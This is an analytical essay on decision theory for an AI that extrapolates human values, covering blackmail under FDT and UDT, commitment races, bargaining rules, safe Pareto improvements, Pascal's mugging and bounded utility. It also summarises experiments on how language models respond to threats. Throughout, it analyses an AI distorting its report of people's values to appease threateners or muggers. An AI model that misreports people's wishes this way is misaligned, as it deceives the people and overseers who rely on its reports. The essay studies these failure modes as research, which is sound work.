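Many philosophers think the FDT agent plainly makes a mistake if it refuses to pay after receiving the blackmail letter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't earn you a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you already have been.

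His example is less damaging to FDT than it first appears. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, FDT tells you to refuse only if people who refuse receive such threats less than a millionth as often as people who pay. If the blackmailer misjudged one refuser in a thousand, an FDT agent would pay the dollar too. The theories therefore disagree only about situations that a refuser almost never meets. But an FDT agent in one of those situations would still accept ruin to save a dollar, and it is fair to ask what they gain by it.

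The LessWrong user dxu replies that you should not assume you are the real person in the story. To predict what you will do, the blackmailer considers a hypothetical version of you who has received the letter, and that version's decision determines whether she sends it. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing for a human whom a blackmailer has merely thought about, but less so for an AI whose predictors might run its entire program, because Elga's argument about duplicates would then give the AI a reason to doubt which copy it is.

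Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an argument from commitment. CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it should also be rational to act as though you had, without paying to be bound. Schwarz rejects this inference. In his view, how you came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises both sides accept, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot prove their view either.

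Critics also suspect that FDT agents are deluded about controlling the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every deterministic agent, including a CDT agent, can take only one action and chooses it by imagining alternatives that will never happen. If this rules out control over a procedure's output, it also rules out control over a single action. Schwarz replies that a CDT agent can imagine being someone who chooses otherwise, which is a possible situation, whereas an FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical function has a value it doesn't have. There is no good account of how to reason from such a supposition, as the proof-searching version of UDT also showed.

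His Procreation case shows another drawback. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have the child. He then lives miserably to secure an existence he already has, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and is happier.

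People building an AI don't have to settle all of this. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants the agent with the best results over its lifetime should count the threats the agent never receives, and that a selfish FDT agent might do better than a selfish CDT agent by that measure. The dispute matters more for the modelled people, such as the mother who would pay a ransom. If Schwarz is right, she may be perfectly rational to pay, and an AI that modelled her as refusing would misreport her wishes.

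Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail without needing a new decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. In the numerical case, a CDT agent that gained 1,000 from defying a threat would refuse, since $-900+1{,}000$ is more than 90. This could work well for an AI that looks after its own money. It suits value extrapolation poorly, because the AI's utilities are supposed to measure how good things are for real people, and its pride would outweigh a severe harm to them. A proud agent would also refuse even when the threatener predicts too poorly for refusal to be worthwhile, whereas a UDT agent would yield.

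### Tests on language models

Language models were not built to follow any of these theories, and the tests so far suggest that their responses to threats are less principled than their opinions about decision theory. The most direct evidence comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which used 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario.

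In preliminary runs, some models never gave in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Such a model is not weighing the harm against the demand, and neither CDT nor FDT would recommend its behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues then adjusted their instructions to make the answers more varied and to stop models from yielding to pointless threats, so the rates in their main experiment don't show how the models behave without these adjustments. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old by 2026 standards.

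The main experiment tested an alternative to refusing, called a surrogate goal. The designers make an agent care about something harmless, such as the threatener burning its own money, exactly as much as it cares about the real harm. A threatener can then threaten to burn $100 instead of spending $100 on rumours, and nobody suffers if the agent refuses. Simply instructing the models to adopt this goal worked poorly. Additional training made them respond to the harmless threat much as they had responded to the real one. So did using separate prompts to detect a harmless threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat and answer that.

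The method with separate prompts had fewer side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1–5%, compared with about 9% for additional training. In value extrapolation, though, a surrogate goal would protect people from the threatened harm without keeping the result accurate, because an AI that gives in to threats as often as before would still report the distorted answer.

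Most other tests use Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second is closed, and it holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them. EDT and FDT recommend taking only the second. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model in its test took only the second box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported the same of models available in early 2026.

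These answers reveal little about blackmail, because an EDT agent takes one box and still pays the blackmailer. A better test would use transparent boxes, with the predictor filling the second box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, while FDT agents take one for the same reason that they refuse to pay after receiving the letter. The write-up of the June 2025 test also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In pilot runs, the models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

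DTBench, a larger set of questions, measures skill and opinion separately. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI capabilities, the set has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and another 130 that probe which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 experiment, used those 130 questions to test whether training can change a model's decision theory.

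The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Against the same opponents, defecting always scores one point more than cooperating, so the training favours reasoning based on causal decision theory (CDT).

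After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked directly. On the opinion questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. The experimenters chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. But the result is a reason for developers to check a model's decision theory after training as well as before, since ordinary competition between copies might push the model towards CDT, and a model that follows CDT would pay blackmailers.

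Models that say they prefer FDT may also not follow it in practice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves, which suggests that they respond to the match and not to the shared identity. A theory based on prediction would recommend this. But when different model families were given the same instruction to be rational, some changed their behaviour in opposite directions. Telling an AI to respond rationally to a threat could therefore make one model more likely to refuse and another more likely to give in.

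## What choosing a policy in advance leaves exposed

UDT turns a prior and a utility function into a policy. It doesn't specify where the prior should come from or how much an agent should learn before settling on one. An AI that extrapolates values faces a further difficulty because it must decide how to respond to threats before it has worked out what people value, and therefore before it has its final utility function.

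### A prior that evidence cannot overrule

In the numerical case, refusal is the better policy only if it prevents more than 99% of threats, and whether it does depends on who makes them. Strategic threateners predict the AI's policy and leave it alone if it would refuse. Stubborn threateners make their threat whatever the AI's policy is, and carry it out if the AI refuses. Suppose the strategic ones predict perfectly, and let $x$ and $y$ be the prior probabilities that the AI faces a strategic or a stubborn threatener. Then

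$$EU(\text{yield})=100-10(x+y)$$

$$EU(\text{refuse})=100-1{,}000y$$

and refusing is better when $x$ is more than 99 times $y$.

An AI whose prior has 1,000 strategic threateners for every stubborn one will refuse. If the true ratio is 10 to 1, then 100 out of 1,100 threateners are stubborn. The AI loses 100,000 in total by refusing, but would have lost 11,000 by yielding to all 1,100. Every threat it receives comes from a stubborn threatener, because the strategic ones have stayed away. An agent that updated on the threat would therefore yield. A UDT agent can also infer that the threatener is stubborn, but it still refuses because it chose its response using the prior odds.

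A UDT agent can respond to experience if its prior favors a policy that does so, such as refusing the first ten threats and yielding to the eleventh. But it will adopt that policy only if its prior gives enough weight to a world full of stubborn threateners. If the prior makes that world too improbable, no number of threats will change what the agent does. Yielding eventually also gives strategic threateners a reason to persist through the first ten refusals.

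The Solomonoff prior may give badly wrong odds. Strategic threateners would need descriptions about seven bits shorter than those of stubborn ones to get 99 times the weight. If anything, the stubborn ones should have the shorter descriptions, since a program that punishes every refusal seems simpler than one that first predicts what its victim will do. This is only a rough guess, because the weights depend on the whole program, including the world around the threatener. Even so, a designer can't assume that a simplicity prior will favour refusal.

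The right policy also depends on how bad the threatened harm is, which the AI may not know until it has extrapolated people's values. If the harm turns out to be 100,000 instead of 1,000, refusing is better only when strategic threateners outnumber stubborn ones by more than 9,999 to 1, so the AI that estimated the ratio at 1,000 to 1 should have yielded.

### Commitment races

An AI could reduce these errors by learning more before it fixes its policy, but waiting can cost it bargaining power. Game theorists illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or dare, meaning drive straight on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, Alice's first:

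| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Alice dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If Alice visibly throws away her steering wheel, Bob's best response is to swerve, and she gets a payoff of 5. Bob can do the same to her. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what others have done.

Suppose Alice expects Bob to commit first if she waits, which would leave her with 1. If she commits now, there is a probability $p$ that Bob has not yet committed and will swerve. Committing is worth

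$$5p-9(1-p)=14p-9,$$

which is more than 1 if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. If both drivers put $p$ at 80%, each expects 2.2 from committing. Both throw away their steering wheels, and each gets −9.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, quotes an essay on these races, which warns that agents will commit "much sooner than would otherwise be optimal", when they may be less intelligent than they will later become. An AI that has just started its extrapolation is in that position, and it would be committing on behalf of people whose wishes it does not yet know.

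A UDT agent has no need to throw away its steering wheel, because it already follows the policy that looked best from its prior. Martín Soto, who had worked on versions of the theory, argued in 2024 that this doesn't free it from commitment races. He began with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

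$$0.5\times 1{,}000-0.5\times 100=450$$

dollars, so a UDT agent pays on heads even though it can see that it has lost.

Soto then replaced the coin with a mathematical fact, whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that works out the digit and acts on it will refuse to pay if the answer goes against it, and so gives up the $450. But knowing the digit might help it elsewhere. Soto argued that every piece of information presents the same choice, because acting on it lets an agent respond better to the world but also gives others a way to manipulate the agent.

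In Chicken, even thinking about Bob's incentives can weaken Alice's position. If she concludes that Bob will dare, she will want to swerve, and if Bob foresees this, he will dare. She might therefore do better to commit before she has thought much about him. Learning everything and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that UDT agents never need to avoid information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted, so knowing more cannot make them worse off unless another agent accepts a loss to punish them for it. Soto accepted this description of UDT, but he was concerned that an agent must decide in advance which information its actions may depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Alice has no reason to fear learning about Bob, but not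 that she and Bob will adopt policies that work well together.

Another commenter suggested that agents should update on calculations but not on observations, so that thinking would never put them at a disadvantage. The commenter accepted that such agents would lose some money in cases like the one with the digit of pi. Soto doubted that all agents would give up the advantage of committing before thinking, and that a sharp line separates calculation from observation.

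Although coordinating well benefits everyone, greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because smarter agents find better ways to take a larger share as well as better ways to cooperate. Soto compared the task to playing Go, where improving makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of yourself. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same approach to updating and coordinate easily.

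### Adding possibilities the agent had missed

Macé and colleagues propose a way for an agent to correct its prior without giving up the benefits of choosing a policy in advance. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who foresees how she will respond. She loses nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves, 1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and 10 if they crash. She knows only of normal predictors, who swerve if they foresee that she will always dare, so she adopts a policy of always daring. Then the predictor dares, and she considers for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does.

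A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new idea that the predictor might be crazy, and crashes. An open-mindedly updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of crazy predictors, and switches to the policy that looks best from that prior. If the revised prior gives crazy predictors a probability $c$, Alice loses $10c$ on average by always daring. She loses 1 by swerving whenever the predictor dares, so she should swerve if $c$ is above 10%. The predictor's daring only brought the possibility that it is crazy to her attention, and she doesn't count it as evidence.

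A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it dares in order to make her think of them. When $c$ is 20%, swerving is still the better policy, because she loses 1 on average by swerving and would lose 2 by always daring. But a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to the normal predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always be best by the revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept some exploitation, because an agent that ignores every new possibility will sometimes crash needlessly.

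A critic of the proposal objected that a threatener could tell an open-minded agent about the threat and wait for it to give in. Macé's co-authors replied that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the start. That reply is good if the agent hears about the possibilities in a balanced way, but a threatener will mention stubborn threateners and leave out anyone who rewards refusal. An agent that trusts its revised prior too soon may be relying on the possibilities the threatener chose to mention.

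An AI that extrapolates values expects to discover much that it didn't know when it started, so open-minded updatelessness suits it better than ordinary UDT does. It could treat values the same way, by asking which policy it would have chosen if it had known from the start what it now knows about people's wishes. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. If a threat has already distorted people's wishes, though, a policy revised to fit them would suit the threatener.

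### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A policy of refusing threats also requires the AI to recognize them, which depends on what would normally happen, called the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob would normally both swerve, Alice threatens Bob by throwing away her steering wheel, because they will crash unless he gives way. But if Alice has the right of way and would normally drive straight on, Bob makes the threat by refusing to swerve. If they assume different disagreement points, each may sincerely believe the other is making the threat, and they will crash if both refuse to give in.

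Some rules for choosing a disagreement point reward people for finding ways to hurt each other. One is the CoCo value, which applies when players can pay each other. It sets the disagreement point at the result of a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's. The players then equally split any gains from cooperating. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor considers a player who invents a harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The harm lowers the other player's payoff at the disagreement point by $1,000, so avoiding it creates $1,000 of gains to split, and the inventor gets $500 without inflicting the harm.

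Diffractor proposes using an equilibrium as the disagreement point instead. In an equilibrium, each player does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, so a harm that doesn't benefit the player inflicting it has no effect. But a game can have several equilibria. Chicken has one in which Alice dares and Bob swerves, and another in which they do the reverse. Each driver would want the disagreement point to be the one in which the other swerves. They could toss a coin between the two, which would be worth 3 to each, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't favour a fair coin over a biased one.

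A commenter on Diffractor's post objected that this approach conflicts with UDT. Diffractor disregards harms that a player would have no reason to inflict after bargaining fails. But a UDT agent may inflict such a harm anyway if a policy of doing so looked best from its prior. The ability to follow through on a policy even when doing so is harmful to oneself makes refusals credible, but it can also make threats credible. The commenter suggested using what actually happens when bargaining fails, but recognized that agents who always reach agreement never find out what that is.

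Diffractor later proposed another rule, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favourite action would earn him $41, but another would give the two of them more in total. Alice offers to pay him enough to bring his total to $41.01 if he chooses the other action. If Bob acquires a weapon he doesn't want to use, he can still earn only $41 on his own, so Alice doesn't have to pay him more. When both players can act, the rule averages what each would get if Alice made the first offer and what each would get if Bob did.

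Bob can still profit from a weapon that goes off only if Alice prevents him from getting what he wants. Diffractor estimates that under the ROSE value such a threat earns Bob no more than he gains from getting his way, however much the weapon would hurt Alice. That is a large improvement on the CoCo value. But a sincere wish to cause harm still counts like any other wish. The hateful minority in Yudkowsky's random-dictator example would demand compensation for giving up a hell they really want, and they would get it under the ROSE value.

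Even sensible people may disagree about which division is fair. Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. Suppose Alice demands $60 of a $100 prize, Bob thinks $50 each is fair, and both get nothing if he refuses. Bob can accept with a probability just below 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by making the demand, and Bob still gets about $33 on average.

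A commenter on Soto's argument recommended the same approach in Chicken. If Bob has committed to daring, Alice could dare with a probability just above 1/7, so that he averages less than the 3 he would get from a fair coin toss. But she would average about −0.4, whereas swerving would give her 1. Soto replied that Bob might also adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differed too much from his own, in which case Alice's policy would not deter him.

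An AI that has not finished its extrapolation has to make these judgements with much less information. Suppose a distant civilization will build something the AI finds objectionable unless the AI reports the distorted result. Whether this is a threat or a hard bargain depends on whether the civilization wanted to build it anyway. The AI cannot observe that, and it may not yet know whether people would object to the thing. The ROSE value doesn't help, because it requires both sides' utility functions and the AI doesn't yet have its own.

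### Making failed bargains less harmful

Agents that can't agree on a fair outcome might still agree to make conflict less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every possible outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome in the original game, and some are better. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would have ended.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in a version of Chicken where Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and Bob nothing. Bob would never choose this by himself, because swerving always gives him more. But 8 is more than the two drivers get in total from any other outcome, so both could benefit if Alice shared it. Before the game, they bind themselves to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and do what the slips require:

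| Alice's slip | Bob's slip | Original payoffs | What the drivers do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

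Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before. If Alice would have dared in the original game, she should now write "dare". She and Bob can both accept the new game even if each expects the other to give way, although they could not have agreed on a winner. If both dare, each now loses 2 instead of 9.

Surrogate goals are a special case of this idea, in which a threatener burns its own money instead of hurting someone. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of refusing every threat, doesn't make the threatener worse off, and that designers can choose one without estimating who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. The threatener also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent is slightly less willing to give in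 to the real one.

Alice and Bob have to bind themselves jointly, which is hard for agents who never meet. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies promises that others can check afterwards, but an AI cannot check what happened in a galaxy it will never observe. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) replaces the joint agreement with programs that read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement on it, they switch to the improvement.

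In one example of the problem, two assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Programs that renegotiate could at least settle on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under their assumptions, each player has good reason to choose a program that secures at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In Chicken without the option to concede, this minimum is 1 instead of −9. The main assumption is that the players are sure nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A threatener might punish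 this willingness in order to keep its victim afraid.

In the numerical case, the guarantee would protect people from harm, but the extrapolation could still be distorted. Both efficient outcomes avoid punishment, but the AI gets 100 if the report is honest and 90 if it is distorted. The AI is therefore guaranteed only 90, which it would also get by yielding.

Safe Pareto improvements depend less on the prior than the other repairs do, because they work whatever the players believe about how a conflict would go. Soto suggested teaching a young AI about these improvements before it makes a naive commitment. But the AI has to know that each new outcome is better for people, and it may be wrong about that before it has extrapolated their values. For example, it might think a distant agent burning its own resources is harmless, then discover that people care about the minds those resources would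 have supported.

### Vast payoffs with nobody to deter

Refusal can protect the AI from a strategic mugger, who has no reason to approach an agent that will never give in. But most hypotheses with vast payoffs involve nobody who would respond to a refusal. Suppose there is a $10^{-20}$ chance that some unknown physical process will cause a loss of $10^{30}$ if the AI reports the honest result. A policy of ignoring this possibility doesn't make it less likely, so a UDT agent with unbounded utility still distorts its report.

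UDT can make Pascal's mugging harder to escape. Normally, an agent can stop worrying about a mugger's threat once evidence shows that the mugger has no magic powers. A UDT agent can also ignore a world its evidence has ruled out, provided nothing there depends on how it acts in the world it observes. But it must still consider any ruled-out world in which someone predicts its behaviour, just as it pays $100 after seeing the coin land heads.

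Suppose the AI's prior gives a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a world containing a powerful predictor, and a measurement will show for certain whether the AI is in that world. If the predictor exists, it will create $10^{30}$ units of value, provided the AI would have reported the distorted result on learning that there was no predictor. The AI takes the measurement and learns that there is none. An agent that updated on this would report the honest result. A UDT agent uses its prior to compare policies and finds that a policy of distorting the result when there is no predictor has an expected gain of $10^{10}$ units and a loss of only 10, so learning that there is no predictor leads it to report the distorted result.

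Someone could also collect such a payment more than once. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) considers a counterfactual mugging that the predictor repeats using the same coin toss. If each request comes with its own prize for tails, an agent that relies on its original prior has as much reason to pay the hundredth time as the first, so a single unlucky toss could cost it everything it has.

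Even if the UDT agent made the best bet available from its prior, the people whose values it is extrapolating live in the world where the bet lost. They get a distorted result in return for a benefit that nobody will receive. De Blanc's 2009 theorem poses a deeper problem because it covers whole policies as well as single actions. When its conditions hold, UDT cannot identify a best policy.

The repairs for threats and bargaining do not help here, because an unknown physical process cannot sign an agreement or threaten something harmless instead. Open-minded updatelessness may make matters worse, because the AI adds each new vast payoff it thinks of to its revised prior, and this can overturn its earlier policy. Changing when the AI chooses does not change the huge utilities or the tiny probabilities, so a defence against Pascal's mugging has to alter one or the other.

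## Bounding the utility function

Bounded utility removes the mugger's main advantage, which is that naming a bigger number costs nothing. Suppose the utility function of the AI in the numerical case has a floor, set so that no loss can exceed 1,000. A stranger threatens a loss of $10^{30}$, and the AI gives the threat a probability of $10^{-20}$. Because the AI counts the loss as only 1,000, the expected loss is

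$$10^{-20}\times 1{,}000=10^{-17},$$

which is negligible beside the cost of 10 for distorting the report. The AI reports the honest result, and the stranger gains nothing by threatening something worse.

Bounding the utility function stops muggings but not ordinary blackmail, because a believable threat can work without a vast payoff. If the AI thinks there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units of utility, the expected loss from honesty is 20, so it gives up 10 to avoid it. Neither the researcher with the virus nor the simulator who ran one copy for every 99 unsimulated AIs needed a vast payoff.

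How much protection the AI gets depends on the size of the bound. If the largest possible loss is $B$, the AI can ignore any threat with a probability below $10/B$.

| Largest possible loss | The AI ignores threats less likely than |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $10^6$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1 in $10^{11}$ |
| $10^{30}$ | 1 in $10^{29}$ |

With a bound, the AI can also work out when to stop looking for new hypotheses. De Blanc's theorems do not apply to bounded utility, and the expected utility of each option always exists. If utilities lie between −900 and 100, hypotheses with a total probability of $\delta$ can change the comparison between two options by at most $1{,}000\delta$. Ordinary considerations favor honesty by 10, so once the remaining hypotheses have a total probability below 1%, they cannot reverse the AI's decision.

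An AI that follows UDT also needs a bound. Refusing threats is its best policy only if refusal prevents nearly all of them, and a mugger can raise the share it must prevent by threatening a larger loss. If losses are capped at 1,000, that share stays at 99% whatever the mugger threatens. If gains are also capped at 1,000, the AI can turn down the predictor who offered $10^{30}$ units of value in a world the AI had already ruled out.

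### A mugging that depends on the bound

In 2012, Fallenstein described a mugging that works only on someone with bounded utility. On the victim's scale, a billion years of enjoyable life are worth 80, a googol years ($10^{100}$) are worth 99, and a googolplex years ($10^{10^{100}}$) are worth 99.9. The victim has already lived for $4\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 4$ years, which puts them just below the maximum of 100.

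A stranger then tells the victim that these memories are false, and that the victim is only a billion years old and lives in a convincing simulation. The stranger offers to extend the victim's life to a googol years for five dollars. If the stranger is telling the truth, paying raises the victim's utility from 80 to 99.

Let $p$ be the probability that the story is true, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between the victim's present utility and 100. If the story is false, nothing the victim could buy with five dollars is worth more than $\varepsilon$. Paying is therefore better whenever

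$$19p>\varepsilon.$$

After $4\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 4$ good years, $\varepsilon$ can be so small that the victim should pay no matter how absurd the story is. The stranger doesn't have to promise anything vast, since a googol years is far less than the victim believes they have already had. A utility function that approached 100 more slowly would only postpone the problem.

An AI could become vulnerable in this way by doing its job well. Suppose it has secured a future whose utility is within $10^{-30}$ of the upper bound, and it has one minor question left to settle. An honest answer can add at most $10^{-30}$. Someone claims that the good future is an illusion and that a distorted answer would raise the real people's utility by 19. If the AI gives this claim a probability of $10^{-20}$, the distorted answer has an expected gain of $1.9\times10^{-19}$, more than a hundred billion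 times what the honest answer could add.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case without a mugger. The citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but their historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. The citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit, which works only if the records are accurate, or give a few people a similar benefit, which works only if the conspiracy was real. If the records are accurate, total utility is already so close to its upper bound that benefiting everyone adds perhaps a billionth of a unit. If they are false, benefiting a few people might add a hundredth. So the citizens should benefit the few even if the chance of a conspiracy is only one in a million.

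One could defend both choices as insurance, because someone who has almost everything has little to lose by guarding against being wrong about that. This reasoning is correct by the agent's own utility function. But the citizens who would miss out on the benefit would be unlikely to agree that it was worth only a billionth of a unit, which suggests that the function describes their values badly.

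### Good things that happen elsewhere

Everything in the world affects how close it is to the utility function's upper bound, including things no one can now change. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. An AI with a bounded utility function might conclude that such improvements are trivial if it learned of those galaxies.

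If the good elsewhere shrank all differences in value between options by the same fraction, the AI would still make the same choices. This happens if each additional fixed amount of good halves the utility function's distance to its ceiling. But such a function has no floor. Each loss of that same amount doubles the distance, so a threat's force would grow faster than the suffering it involved. A function with both a floor and a ceiling can't shrink all differences equally, so facts about distant places can change which option is best.

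Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which another galaxy may contain a large population, and nobody here can affect whether it does. One option creates an equally large population here, but only in an unlikely case where the other galaxy is empty. A second option creates a trillion times as many people and is a trillion times as likely to succeed, but it works only if the other galaxy is populated. If that galaxy's population already brings utility close enough to its upper bound, an agent with a bounded utility function will not prefer the second option.

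Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, calls this kind of complaint the Egyptology Objection, because a choice made today would depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Bounded utility violates a principle he proposes, Background Independence, on which adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome should never change the ranking of two options.

Uncertainty about the background can even make a bounded agent take the long shots that a bound was supposed to rule out. Wilkinson compares a certain gain of $v$ with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ of gaining $V$, then adds the same uncertain amount of value to both options to represent what may have happened elsewhere. If that amount could lie anywhere in a wide enough range, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. The risky option then stochastically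 dominates the safe one, so any agent with a bounded but always increasing utility function prefers it.

For this to happen, $V$ must be large enough and the uncertainty must have very heavy tails, with a width of at least $v/\epsilon$. With $v=10$ and $\epsilon=10^{-20}$, the width must be at least $10^{21}$, in the same units as the gain. Wilkinson grants that an agent might know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such a wide range. An AI estimating the total value of the universe might not know enough to rule it out.

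A designer could instead tell the AI to count only the value it adds. Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies would then no longer affect the calculation. But two AIs with the same values could disagree about whether to save someone's life merely because one had already done more good.

### Choosing a bound and doubting it

Choosing a bound is difficult because low and high bounds both have drawbacks. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post in favour of bounded utility, objected that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity, the common failure to care more about larger numbers of victims. The commenter added that a bound high enough to avoid this is practically the same as no bound. The post's author replied that the bound is very high, above what the author hopes humanity will achieve if superintelligence turns out well, but "not wildly higher".

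An AI with a low floor would have little reason to make a disaster smaller. If torturing a million people already lowers its utility by nearly 1,000 units, torturing a billion lowers it hardly any further, so the AI would sacrifice almost nothing to spare the other 999 million. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has a floor at all, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. They add that an agent near its floor becomes eager to gamble because it has little left to lose.

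A very high bound fails for a different reason. In a dialogue that opens Kosonen (2022), *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Satan offers Pascal a one-in-a-googolplex chance of creating a thousand googolplex happy planets, in exchange for almost certain agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal reasons as he did with Bostrom's mugger and concludes that the offer is excellent. Kosonen points out that Pascal's utility need not be unbounded for him to reach this conclusion, as long as its upper and lower limits are far enough apart.

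Even a well-chosen bound may not hold if the AI doubts that it is correct. Suppose the AI is almost sure that no loss can exceed 1,000, but thinks there is one chance in a million that the true limit is $10^{30}$ or more. It faces a threat of $10^{30}$ with a probability of $10^{-20}$. The possibility of a higher limit contributes an expected loss of

$$10^{-20}\times10^{-6}\times10^{30}=10^4,$$

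so the AI complies to avoid losing 10. One reply is that the AI should average the candidate utility functions and treat the result as its real one. The average has a bound if each higher limit is sufficiently improbable. But the mugger can keep naming higher limits, and if their probabilities fall too slowly, the average has no bound.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. They consider an agent that is unsure which theory of value is true, where each theory ranks gambles by expected utility and the agent does too. They also assume that if every theory the agent takes seriously ranks one option at least as high as another, and some theory ranks it higher, the agent prefers it. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

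$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2+\dots+\alpha_nu_n,$$

where every weight is positive. If one theory says that value increases without limit, $u$ has no upper bound, however small that theory's weight, because the bounded theories can't offset an unlimited term. Apart from exceptional cases in which unbounded theories cancel out, an agent can avoid recklessness only by giving unbounded theories no credence at all. An AI that is still working out what people value could hardly justify that.

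### Which ways of combining theories resist fanaticism

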